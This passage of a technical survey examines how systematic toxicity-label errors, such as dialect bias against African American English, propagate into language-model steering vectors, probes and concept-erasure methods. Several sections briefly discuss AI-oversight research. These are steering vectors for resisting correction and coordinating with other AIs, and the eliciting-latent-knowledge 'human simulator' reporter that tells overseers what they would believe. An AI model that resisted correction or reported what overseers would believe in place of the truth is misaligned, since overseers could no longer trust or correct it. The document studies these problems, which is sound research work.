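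Their third kind of damage, replacing pairs for one behavior with pairs for another, turned the vector. Of their tests, this is the closest to structured label error, because the bad examples all pull in a consistent direction. The effects were clearest for behaviors whose vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, such as coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction, which had a cosine of −0.67 in the Llama model. If two such vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the average by about 24 degrees and cut its length almost in half. In the Llama model, steering toward the intended behavior got weaker and the other behavior got stronger. In some tests on the two larger models, the other behavior did not get stronger.

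When the behaviors were similar, the intended one sometimes got stronger, but the replacement pairs still added a clear bias toward the other. Anderson and colleagues warn that this side effect may go unnoticed because steering still appears to work. A general knowledge test wouldn't reveal it either, since the models' scores on a short version of the MMLU exam barely changed.

For a difference of means, the error rate within each labeled group matters more than the overall error rate. In a dataset of contrast pairs, 10% corruption means that 10% of each group is mislabeled. In the worked example, only 8.2% of all labels are wrong, but because harmful texts are rare, the 720 false positives make up 44% of the group labeled toxic. The paper's main finding, that steering mostly survives 10–20% corruption, therefore shouldn't reassure someone who labels toxicity with a classifier.

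Anderson and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary average with robust ones, which limit the influence of unusual points. The most successful, the Lee–Valiant estimator, uses the ordinary average to find a central region and gives less weight to points farther outside it. With up to 30% random text, it matched an average of the good examples alone. When labels were swapped, it restored much of the direction's lost length but not its angle. It also mostly repaired the damage from dissimilar behaviors. Several other robust averages were barely better than the ordinary one, and some detected no outliers. Using ten times as many training pairs reduced the random variation but did not change the basic results.

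The Lee–Valiant estimator was much less reliable when the two behaviors were similar. In one case, the researchers mixed power-seeking examples into the wealth-seeking data. The estimator treated the correct examples as outliers and produced a vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average did.

That study did not test the estimator on dialect errors, and there is reason to doubt it would help. A harmless AAE sentence that a classifier labels toxic is still an ordinary sentence, so its hidden state may not be unusual enough for the estimator to discount. If AAE texts did lie far from the center of the toxic group, the estimator would discount all of them, including the harmful ones that the classifier labeled correctly.

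### The case that a probe can outperform its labeler

A direction may be more accurate than the labels used to find it. A large language model is trained on far more text than any toxicity classifier and may already represent harm well. The labels then only need to identify the right concept. If harm is easier to find in the hidden states than the labeler's particular mistakes, the probe will learn harm and avoid many of the mistakes.

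The example with evenly spread errors is a simple case of this. The difference of means still pointed exactly at harm, even though 44% of the texts in the toxic group didn't belong there. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) proves a much stronger result in a mathematical setting that covers linear probes. In that setting, a strong model can learn the correct rule from a weaker model's labels even when those labels look almost like random guesses and the strong model could copy them perfectly.

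The best-known experiments come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on labels from much smaller ones and asked how much of the difference in ability they recovered:

recovered = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student did no better than its labeler and 1 if it matched the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied the labeler's mistakes less often than smaller ones. On the task closest to judging harm, predicting which chatbot answers people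 prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

Most of those experiments retrained the whole model, but linear probes on frozen models showed similar trends. In one test, AlexNet, an old vision model, labeled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A linear probe trained on those labels, using the features of a newer model, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

A model can also represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular systematic error when the name was "Bob". When judging the sentiment of product reviews for Bob, for example, a model was trained to call a review positive if it contained any of 2,000 positive words. The researchers then trained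 probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

This result shows that information about the truth can survive in the hidden states. People sometimes cite it as evidence that probes can recover the truth from bad labels, but the probes in those tests learned from Alice's labels, which were correct. The same experiments offer some evidence that probes trained on mistaken labels often don't find that information. Mallen and colleagues trained baseline probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, using the last layer. On hard questions, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the true answers, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on Alice's labels in her prompts averaged 0.87. For sentiment, the figures were 0.69 and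 0.99. The comparison is harsh, because the researchers had trained the models to produce Bob's answers, which must have made those answers easy to read from the last layer. Still, the probes learned Bob's mistakes even though the same hidden states contained information about the truth.

### When the mistakes are easier to learn

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a theoretical version of this problem. A model predicts what security cameras will show, and a plan tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine. People want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's latent knowledge, and they supply the training answers. One possible reporter answers honestly from that knowledge. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. If the training examples include only situations that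 people judge correctly, both reporters fit them perfectly.

For a toxicity direction, the counterpart of the human simulator is a probe that predicts the classifier's label. Because the training labels contain mistakes, this probe fits them better than a probe that detects actual toxicity. The two would fit equally well if the labels were all correct.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a training rule meant to favor the honest reporter by rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. It gives a counterexample in which the simulator earns the reward by randomizing its answers. This works when the simulator is much simpler than the honest reporter. That may well be the case for toxicity, since reacting to certain words, as a classifier does, is probably simpler than judging who gets hurt.

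Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of labeling error matters. Using hidden states for a set of science questions, they trained weak labelers on only some of the entries. The student probe had all of the entries, so it could reproduce any labeler's mistakes exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than its labelers. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they matched the weak labelers' error rate, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the output of one restricted labeler. The student's accuracy rose to about that of the labeler without the flips, but no higher. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the difference of means does in the worked example.

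Fine-tuning whole models gave the same result. When all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, student models learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, each prompt included a sentence giving the weak model's answer, so the student could simply copy it. The share of the performance gap recovered dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

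Errors tied to a salient attribute are the hardest case because they are consistent and easy to predict from the hidden state. Salience also has an effect when no labels are wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to draw out a model's own judgment using either no labels or labels only for easier tasks. In some tests, which used Civil Comments, the prompt specified which of two competing properties of a comment to judge. Most methods found whichever property was more salient to the model, regardless of the prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on choosing the better of two poems, with "better" secretly defined as mentioning the sun. That concept wasn't salient to the model as a kind of quality, and the method did no better than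 chance.

Toxicity was the more salient property in the Civil Comments tests. This partly supports the argument that probes can outperform their labelers, since a salient concept is easier to recover from poor labels. But the dataset's toxicity labels record what crowd workers called toxic. A model trained on the same internet text that crowd workers read may represent their idea of toxicity very clearly, including their tendency to react to certain words. If so, their idea of toxicity would be the easiest pattern to find, and a probe would learn it even if its own labels were somewhat better.

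A probe can also be more accurate than its labeler and still treat dialects unequally. Suppose that, in the worked example, c and d both have length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. A monitor that scores texts with the difference of means and raises an alarm above 0.35 would be right about true harm for 95.2% of texts, compared with 91.8% for the labeler. It would also raise fewer false alarms than the labeler in both dialects.

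| | Labeler | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about true harm | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Harmless AAE texts flagged | 20% | 13% |
| Other harmless texts flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 4 | 6.6 |

The exact figures depend on the noise and the threshold, which are both invented. But in this case the monitor is clearly more accurate than its labeler, even though the relative gap between the dialects grows. Overall accuracy, the usual evidence in this debate, therefore can't show whether a direction has inherited a structured error.

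*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines a related situation in image classifiers. The researchers kept the models' features fixed and trained only the final layer, which is similar to training a linear probe. The labeler had learned from data in which, for example, most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Students trained on its labels still outperformed it when their data had the same proportion of unusual pictures, such as waterbirds on land, as the labeler's data. The improvement shrank as the two proportions moved apart, and their theory predicts that it can vanish however many pictures the labeler labels. With a biased labeler, giving the student more balanced data reduced its advantage. Although the setting differs from the worked example, balancing the examples doesn't make up for a biased labeler in either case.

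Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the labeler was biased and the new data was balanced, retraining helped partly by discarding more of the minority group's examples. It would therefore be a poor fix for a toxicity monitor that handles a minority dialect badly.

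Methods that correct individual labels also struggle when the errors cluster. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined an existing method that corrects a label using the most similar examples. It worked well when every group had the same error rate, but much worse when the errors were concentrated in minority groups, even if the total number of errors was moderate. Their own method held up better. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, trusted reference set with correct labels and known groups.

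Some outside information of this kind is necessary. The same texts, hidden states and labels are compatible with two possibilities: the 360 flagged AAE texts could be harmless and the labeler wrong, or they could be harmful and the labeler right. Any method that uses only the hidden states and labels will produce the same direction in both cases. It can favor one possibility by assuming that the more natural pattern in the hidden states is the true one, but only a separate judgment of the texts can show whether that assumption holds for a given dialect and model.

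## What concept erasure removes when the labels are wrong

Concept erasure changes a model's hidden states so that a classifier can no longer predict a text's label from them. Some erasure methods have mathematical proofs, but these apply to the labels the researcher supplies. In the worked example, 44% of the texts labeled toxic are harmless. A proof that nobody can recover those labels does not establish how much information about harm or dialect the hidden states still contain.

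### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed hidden states and project out its weights too.
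4. Stop when no new classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because many directions can partly predict the same label. With two labels, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on gender in GloVe, a set of vectors that each represent a single word. They labeled words by their position along the direction between "she" and "he", marking the 7,500 at each end as female-biased or male-biased. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can also learn curved boundaries, still reached 85%. If the she–he direction put a word in the wrong group, INLP hid that mistaken label along with the correct ones. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on its training data and that "the burden of verification remains on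 the user".

### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed how to remove everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every labeled group has the same average hidden state. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average hidden state. Because the usual loss functions are convex, giving every text in a group that average output never raises the group's average loss. If all the groups share one average hidden state, they also share one average output, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

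Projecting out the difference of means is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other information in the vectors less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change to the hidden states:

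r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the hidden states. W is a whitening transformation, which gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between directions. P keeps only the part of the whitened state that varies with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two labels, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·v)] v, where w = Σ⁻¹v

with v as the difference of means and Σ as the covariance of all the hidden states. LEACE therefore uses both kinds of direction. It measures the concept with the probe direction w, then subtracts along v.

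When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. It also covers only the labels, rather than the concept they stand for. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. The labels came from SpaCy, an automatic tagger, so the experiment strictly measured how much the model relies on whatever SpaCy's tags capture. That distinction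 probably matters little for nouns and verbs, but it matters a great deal for toxicity.

### The projection step in the worked example

In the worked example, c stands for harm, d stands for African American English (AAE), and the difference of means was

v = 0.544c + 0.159d

Suppose c and d both have length 1, and a researcher projects out v. The two labeled groups now have the same average, so the linear guarantee holds. But v doesn't point exactly along c, so part of the harm signal survives:

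c becomes 0.28u

d becomes −0.96u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The hidden states keep 28% of the length of the harm signal and 96% of that of the dialect signal, both along u but with opposite signs. The group labeled toxic contains more harmful texts, which push its average one way along u, and more AAE texts, which push it the other way. These effects cancel, so both groups average −0.164 along u.

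Someone who knows a text's dialect can still use what remains of the harm signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, as in the earlier monitor example, a linear score can rank a random harmful text above a random harmless one in the same dialect 99% of the time before the projection and 75% of the time after it. LEACE leaves the same information behind because it subtracts along the same v.

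The projection also moves every harmless AAE text by 0.28 but leaves the other harmless texts where they were. The model's later layers were trained on the original hidden states and have not been retrained on the shifted ones. If a later layer measures harm along c, for instance, AAE now lowers that measurement by 0.27.

If d is twice as long as c, projecting out v leaves 51% of the harm signal and moves harmless AAE texts by 1.01. If the errors were spread evenly across the dialects, projecting out v would remove all of the harm signal and leave dialect unchanged.

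INLP can go wrong in a different way because the direction its first classifier finds usually isn't v, so removing it leaves a small difference between the labeled groups. A second round would remove that difference and everything else left in the plane that contains c and d, erasing both the harm signal and all information about dialect.

### Why correlated features disappear too

Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe can put weight on unrelated features even when it doesn't need them, and they used this result to analyze INLP. They considered a model with one set of features for its main task and another for an unwanted concept. If the concept probe uses both sets, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't separate them. If the probe uses only main-task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each further round generally shrinks the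 hidden states, so enough rounds of INLP can destroy everything in them.

They then tested this on tweets. The main task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, and the concept to remove was the author's race, inferred from the use of African American English (AAE). They began with a "clean" classifier, trained on tweets from only one racial group so that it couldn't use race as a shortcut. A good removal method should not change how this classifier performs. But INLP reduced its accuracy to below 60%, where 50% is chance, whenever race and sentiment were correlated in the data used for removal. Accuracy did not fall this far when they were uncorrelated.

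The classifier stayed frozen in that test, which puts INLP at a disadvantage, because Ravfogel and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer after the projection. But their results on tweets from the same source show a similar pattern. When AAE tweets made up half of both the happy and the sad class, INLP reduced sentiment accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When they made up 80% of the happy class and 20% of the sad class, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. INLP should cause some of that loss, since the original classifier could use dialect as a clue to sentiment. But a classifier without that clue reached 75%, so INLP probably removed real information about sentiment too.

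Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably help. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues stopped it when main-task accuracy began to drop. Changing the unwanted concept in the text then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a model's representation to keep a probe from predicting the concept. On the AAE tweets, it didn't significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on race.

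LEACE avoids some of this damage because it removes far fewer dimensions. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. However, LEACE cannot separate features that belong to the concept from features that merely correlate with the labels, since both contribute to the difference between the class means.

### Separating harm from dialect with more labels

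One remedy is to label the nuisance attribute as well. In the worked example, harm is equally common in both dialects, so the average AAE text differs from the average other text by exactly d. A researcher with correct dialect labels could project out d and then compute the toxicity direction from the same faulty toxicity labels. The result would be 0.544c, which points in the direction of harm.

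This works only because the harm rates are equal. If 20% of AAE texts and 10% of other texts were harmful, the dialect difference would be d + 0.1c, and projecting it out would remove a little of the harm signal. The researcher could notice this only with some trustworthy information about harm. The dialect labels can be wrong too, especially if they come from another classifier.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, use the labels for the main task and the unwanted concept together. They fit a logistic regression for each and require the two weight vectors to be at right angles. They then project out the main-task vector and refit both, repeating this until a statistical test finds no main-task information left. The latest vector for the unwanted concept should then contain no main-task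 information either, so they mark it for removal and look for the next one. In tests on two image datasets and one text dataset, this separated main-task features from unwanted-concept features better than earlier methods did.

The method assumes that the directions of the two concepts, or at least a useful part of each, are at right angles, which is true in the worked example. With toxicity as the main task and dialect as the unwanted concept, the constraint would push the toxicity vector away from d and toward c. It would not push the vector away from an attribute that nobody labeled, such as friendly swearing.

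Other methods use main-task labels to protect useful information. SPLINCE, as described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), equalizes the averages as LEACE does but preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the main-task label. The paper proves a limit on all erasers, including SPLINCE, when the main-task label and the unwanted attribute are associated, as toxicity labels and dialect are in the worked example. In that case, no eraser can make the attribute linearly unpredictable both across all texts and among texts with the same main-task label, unless it also destroys the linear main-task signal.

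They recommend the second condition. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes only the information about the attribute that remains among examples with the same main-task label. Fitting it requires an attribute label and a main-task label for every example. They tested it on images. In chest X-rays, LEACE made a linear classifier worse at detecting a collapsed lung, and TC-LEACE recovered most of the loss.

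That choice makes sense when the main-task labels are correct. With correct harm labels, TC-LEACE would remove exactly d from the worked example. With the faulty labels, one third of the AAE texts labeled toxic are harmful, compared with two thirds of the other texts labeled toxic, so harm partly predicts dialect within that group. The group labeled non-toxic has almost no such pattern, so equalizing the averages of AAE and other texts within each group means removing two different combinations of c and d. Together, those combinations span the whole plane, so TC-LEACE would remove the entire harm signal. Real hidden states have more dimensions and would probably retain some of it, but adding main-task labels doesn't help if those labels are wrong.

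### Stronger erasure in 2026

Linear erasure leaves information that a nonlinear classifier can recover, and recent methods try to remove that as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, which trains a series of small networks to transform the hidden states gradually. Each network reduces HSIC, a statistic that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two variables are independent. One version needs only labels for the attribute to erase, and the other also uses main-task labels to decide what to keep. Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to erase labeled gender from the hidden states for biographies.

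Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each hidden state into a code and a decoder to rebuild the hidden state from the code plus the concept label. Their training loss is

loss = reconstruction error + λ HSIC(code, label)

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. On BERT biographies, after erasure reduced gender recognition to about 56%, a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues also erased dialect from two sets of tweets. They measured how well a new classifier could recover the dialect label, and their method kept more main-task information than the version of Obliviator without main-task labels. They point out that the dataset's "race"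 labels are proxies based on dialect.

In a separate toxicity experiment in the same paper, Simai and colleagues labeled prompts from RealToxicityPrompts toxic if their published Perspective score was at least 0.5 and non-toxic if it was at most 0.25. They trained the encoder and decoder on the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, then had the decoder change "toxic" to "non-toxic" as the model wrote. The average Detoxify score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at the mildest of three settings and to 0.018 at the strongest, where the text also became noticeably less fluent. They measured toxicity, fluency and topic, but not dialect.

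Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, edit the model's weights. Their method, GLOSS, has three stages. First, it compares the model's internal outputs for pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracts the main directions of difference in each layer. Next, it translates each direction into the vocabulary words that it most promotes and ranks the direction by

score = (top words on a bad-words list) / (number of top words)

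Finally, it combines the highest-ranked directions from all layers into one "global toxic subspace" and projects that subspace out of the weights. Duan and colleagues argue for removing a whole subspace because suppressing the 500 most toxic individual vectors lowered Detoxify scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

The bad-words list acts as a second labeler. A direction that promotes swearing gets a high score whether the swearing is hostile or friendly, while a direction for polite contempt may score zero. Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list.

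REPO, from Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, retrains the model with the help of a discriminator. The discriminator is a small network that looks at the hidden state of each token and predicts whether it came from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. The model trains in the opposite direction, to make that prediction harder, while a second part of the loss keeps its behavior on non-toxic text close to the original:

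loss = α × (change on non-toxic text) − (1 − α) × (discriminator's error)

REPO trains on the pairs that Lee and colleagues generated with their Jigsaw-trained probe. It labels every token in the toxic continuation "toxic", including the harmless words. Perspective then scores the results, so REPO's labels and its scorer both come from Jigsaw. For the smallest GPT-2 model, REPO's toxicity score on those pairs was 0.096, compared with 0.151 for the preference training method that Lee and colleagues used.

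| Work | Labels used for erasure | How the researchers judged success | Dialect or identity effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues | Gender labels on biographies | Classifiers trained to recover gender and profession | Gender, as the attribute to erase |
| Simai and colleagues, tweets | Dialect labels standing in for race | Classifiers trained to recover dialect and main-task labels | Dialect, as the attribute to erase |
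| Simai and colleagues, toxicity | Perspective scores in RealToxicityPrompts | Detoxify, fluency and topic | Not measured |
| Duan and colleagues | Toxic and non-toxic sentence pairs, plus a bad-words list | Detoxify and general capabilities | Not among the main measures |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Pairs generated with a Jigsaw-trained probe | Perspective, fluency and resistance to attacks | Not among the stated metrics |

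### Does more complete erasure copy more of the errors?

None of these experiments compares weaker and stronger erasure using labels with known dialect errors, so any answer is partly an inference. The worked example shows why complete erasure could do more damage. The labeler flags 27% of all AAE texts and 13.5% of the others. If a classifier could still identify dialect perfectly from the hidden states, it could use dialect to help predict the label. An eraser that makes the labels completely unpredictable must therefore remove at least some information about dialect. With correct labels, 10% of the texts in each dialect would be labeled toxic, so a complete eraser could leave the dialect information intact.

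Erasure can make a representation completely independent of the labels and still leave information about both dialect and harm. For example, an erased representation could sort the 10,000 texts into two bins, with all 1,800 harmless AAE texts and 611 harmless texts in other varieties in the first, and everything else in the second. The labeler flagged 16.2% of each bin, so knowing a text's bin doesn't help predict its label. But every text in the first bin is harmless, and about 75% are in AAE.

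Simai and colleagues' proofs assume that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, so they used a simulation to test what happens when it isn't. They generated artificial data from three hidden quantities and made the concept depend increasingly on one of them. Their eraser kept prediction of the concept at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, it removed more of the related quantity but preserved the other two almost perfectly. This suggests that if a labeler's errors tie toxicity labels to dialect, erasing toxicity would plausibly remove information about dialect too.

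The assumption fails for their toxicity data. Simai and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted the toxicity label 71.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. An eraser can't make those labels unpredictable without removing some information about topic. That would be true even if every label were correct, because some topics attract more abuse. But labeling errors can strengthen the link between topic and label, for example if the scorer rates text as more toxic just because it mentions an identity group.

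REPO's discriminator might still learn to detect harm first and pick up few of the labeler's mistakes, as the student models of Burns and colleagues did when the errors were random. But those students reproduced systematic errors. If the discriminator does too, longer training or a more powerful discriminator would remove more of both the real toxicity and the wrongly labeled language.

Such mistakes may also be harder to reverse. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues designed REPO to resist "relearning", in which someone restores toxic behavior by training the edited model on as few as 10 examples, and they report that it does so better than earlier methods. The same resistance could hinder a developer who wants to restore harmless AAE phrases that the labels wrongly marked as toxic. A developer can undo steering by no longer adding the vector, but after GLOSS or REPO the reliable remedy is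 to restore the original weights, which someone who received only the edited model may not have.

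## Dialect: when harmless speech is labeled toxic

The labeler in the worked example wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts in African American English (AAE) and 5% of other harmless texts. Those rates are invented, but classifiers trained on real labels have had wider gaps. Sap and colleagues trained one on tweets that crowd workers had labeled. Among tweets that the workers had not labeled offensive, it flagged 46% of those in AAE and 9% of those in white-aligned English, the variety most associated with white Americans.

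### From crowd workers to classifiers

The 46% figure comes from a collection of about 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues released in 2017. Workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Sap and colleagues also used about 100,000 tweets from Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, whose workers labeled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect. It had learned which words are typical of AAE from 60 million tweets and census data on the racial makeup of the places they were sent from.

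The more a tweet looked like AAE, the more likely workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the Davidson tweets) or abusive (about 0.35 in the Founta tweets). The more serious labels correlated much less with dialect (0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta tweets and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the Davidson tweets). So workers seem to have marked AAE as rude much more often than as an attack on a group. The choice of tweets may also explain part of the correlation. Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets using terms from a hate speech database, and such a search will also find AAE tweets that use those terms in a friendly way.

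The classifiers added their own errors. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means that the classifier labeled a tweet offensive (or abusive, for the Founta tweets) when the workers had not.

| | Davidson tweets | Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets wrongly flagged | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy on AAE | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy on white-aligned English | 87.5% | 82.7% |

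The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, even though it was five times as likely to flag an AAE tweet that workers had not called offensive. It mislabeled only 5.7% of all the AAE tweets. If it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the ones workers had not called offensive, those can't have made up more than about 12% of the AAE test set. The workers had labeled the rest offensive, so the classifier could match their labels nearly every time by labeling almost every tweet offensive. A researcher who judged a probe by its accuracy on held-out labels would see no sign of this problem.

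Sap and colleagues then ran the Davidson classifier on tweets from outside the collection. On average, it gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. The gap was smaller among users who had reported their race in a survey, with averages of 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. Sap and colleagues treated these gaps as bias, explicitly assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

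They also tested whether workers would rate the same tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. Five workers rated each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said in 42.5% of ratings that an AAE tweet could offend someone. That share fell to 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the race prompt. The share of ratings in which workers were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 23.2% with the dialect shown and 18.0% with the race prompt, but only the second drop was statistically significant.

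The ratings therefore depended on information that isn't in a tweet's text. The experiment had no independent standard of harm, so it can't show which ratings were right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that three quarters of the workers were white.

### The annotators' beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined which people rate African American English (AAE) as toxic. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five were in AAE (one began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off"), five contained swearing, and five expressed racist views about Black people. In a second study, closer to ordinary labeling work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post got two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators.

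The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward racial minorities. People who scored high on this scale tended to rate AAE as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic, as did more conservative participants. In the first study, scores on the scale had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts.

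These correlations don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings, but they suggest that the two errors often come from the same people. If such annotators label the data for a toxicity direction, harmless AAE posts end up in the toxic group and racist posts in the non-toxic group. In the terms of the worked example, the first error raises the dialect term and the second lowers the harm term. *Annotators with Attitudes* also reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale.

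### What a gap in scores can show

The gap persists in tools that researchers still use. In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, the average toxicity score was almost twice as high for AAE tweets as for standard-English ones (0.279 and 0.148). The difference varied widely by type of toxicity. Average threat scores were close, at 0.008 and 0.006, but obscenity scores averaged 0.186 for AAE and 0.077 for standard English, and "identity hate" scores were almost nine times as high for AAE.

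Since the two sets contained different tweets, these averages aren't proof of bias. The gap is the sum of two parts:

gap = Σ pₐ(k) [sₐ(k) − sₛ(k)] + Σ [pₐ(k) − pₛ(k)] sₛ(k)

Here k is a kind of content, such as a joke or a threat. The shares of that content in the AAE and standard-English tweets are pₐ(k) and pₛ(k), and its average scores are sₐ(k) and sₛ(k). The first sum measures how differently the classifier scores the two dialects when the content is the same, and the second measures the effect of differences in what people wrote.

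Suppose a classifier ignored dialect and gave 0.7 to every tweet with swearing and 0.06 to every tweet without it. It would produce roughly Ghimire's averages if 34% of the AAE tweets and 14% of the non-AAE tweets contained swearing, and the first sum would be zero. The classifier could still be wrong, since much of the swearing might be harmless. It is also unclear whether swearing should count as content or as part of the dialect, since "his ass" in "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "him".

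Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which features of AAE lead classifiers to label tweets offensive or hateful. They trained new classifiers on the Davidson and Founta tweets, then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share that the Davidson classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the Founta classifier labeled hateful fell from 28% to 5%. AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out", made little difference.

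In a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning, so leftover swear words may explain some of the remaining flags. Harris and colleagues also had no standard-English tweets for comparison. Still, their results suggest that word choice accounts for more of the error than grammar does. Testing a classifier only on pairs that differ in grammar, such as Ghimire's "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying", could therefore miss most of the problem.

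### What detoxification did to GPT-2

The most direct evidence that such errors reach a language model comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021). They detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways, all using labels from Civil Comments. They dropped comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic, which left the clearer labels.

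Their methods were further training on non-toxic comments, output filtering (generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier scored as least toxic), PPLM, and GeDi, which combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labeled comments. PPLM shifts the hidden states along an attached classifier's gradient, which makes it the closest to steering with a concept direction. If the classifier is a linear probe that acts directly on the hidden state h, and p is its estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, the gradient toward "non-toxic" is

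∇ₕ log(1 − p) = −p w

Each step moves the hidden state against the probe's direction w, as in ordinary steering, but the step gets longer as p rises. A harmless sentence whose toxicity the classifier overrates is therefore moved further than a harmless sentence it scores correctly.

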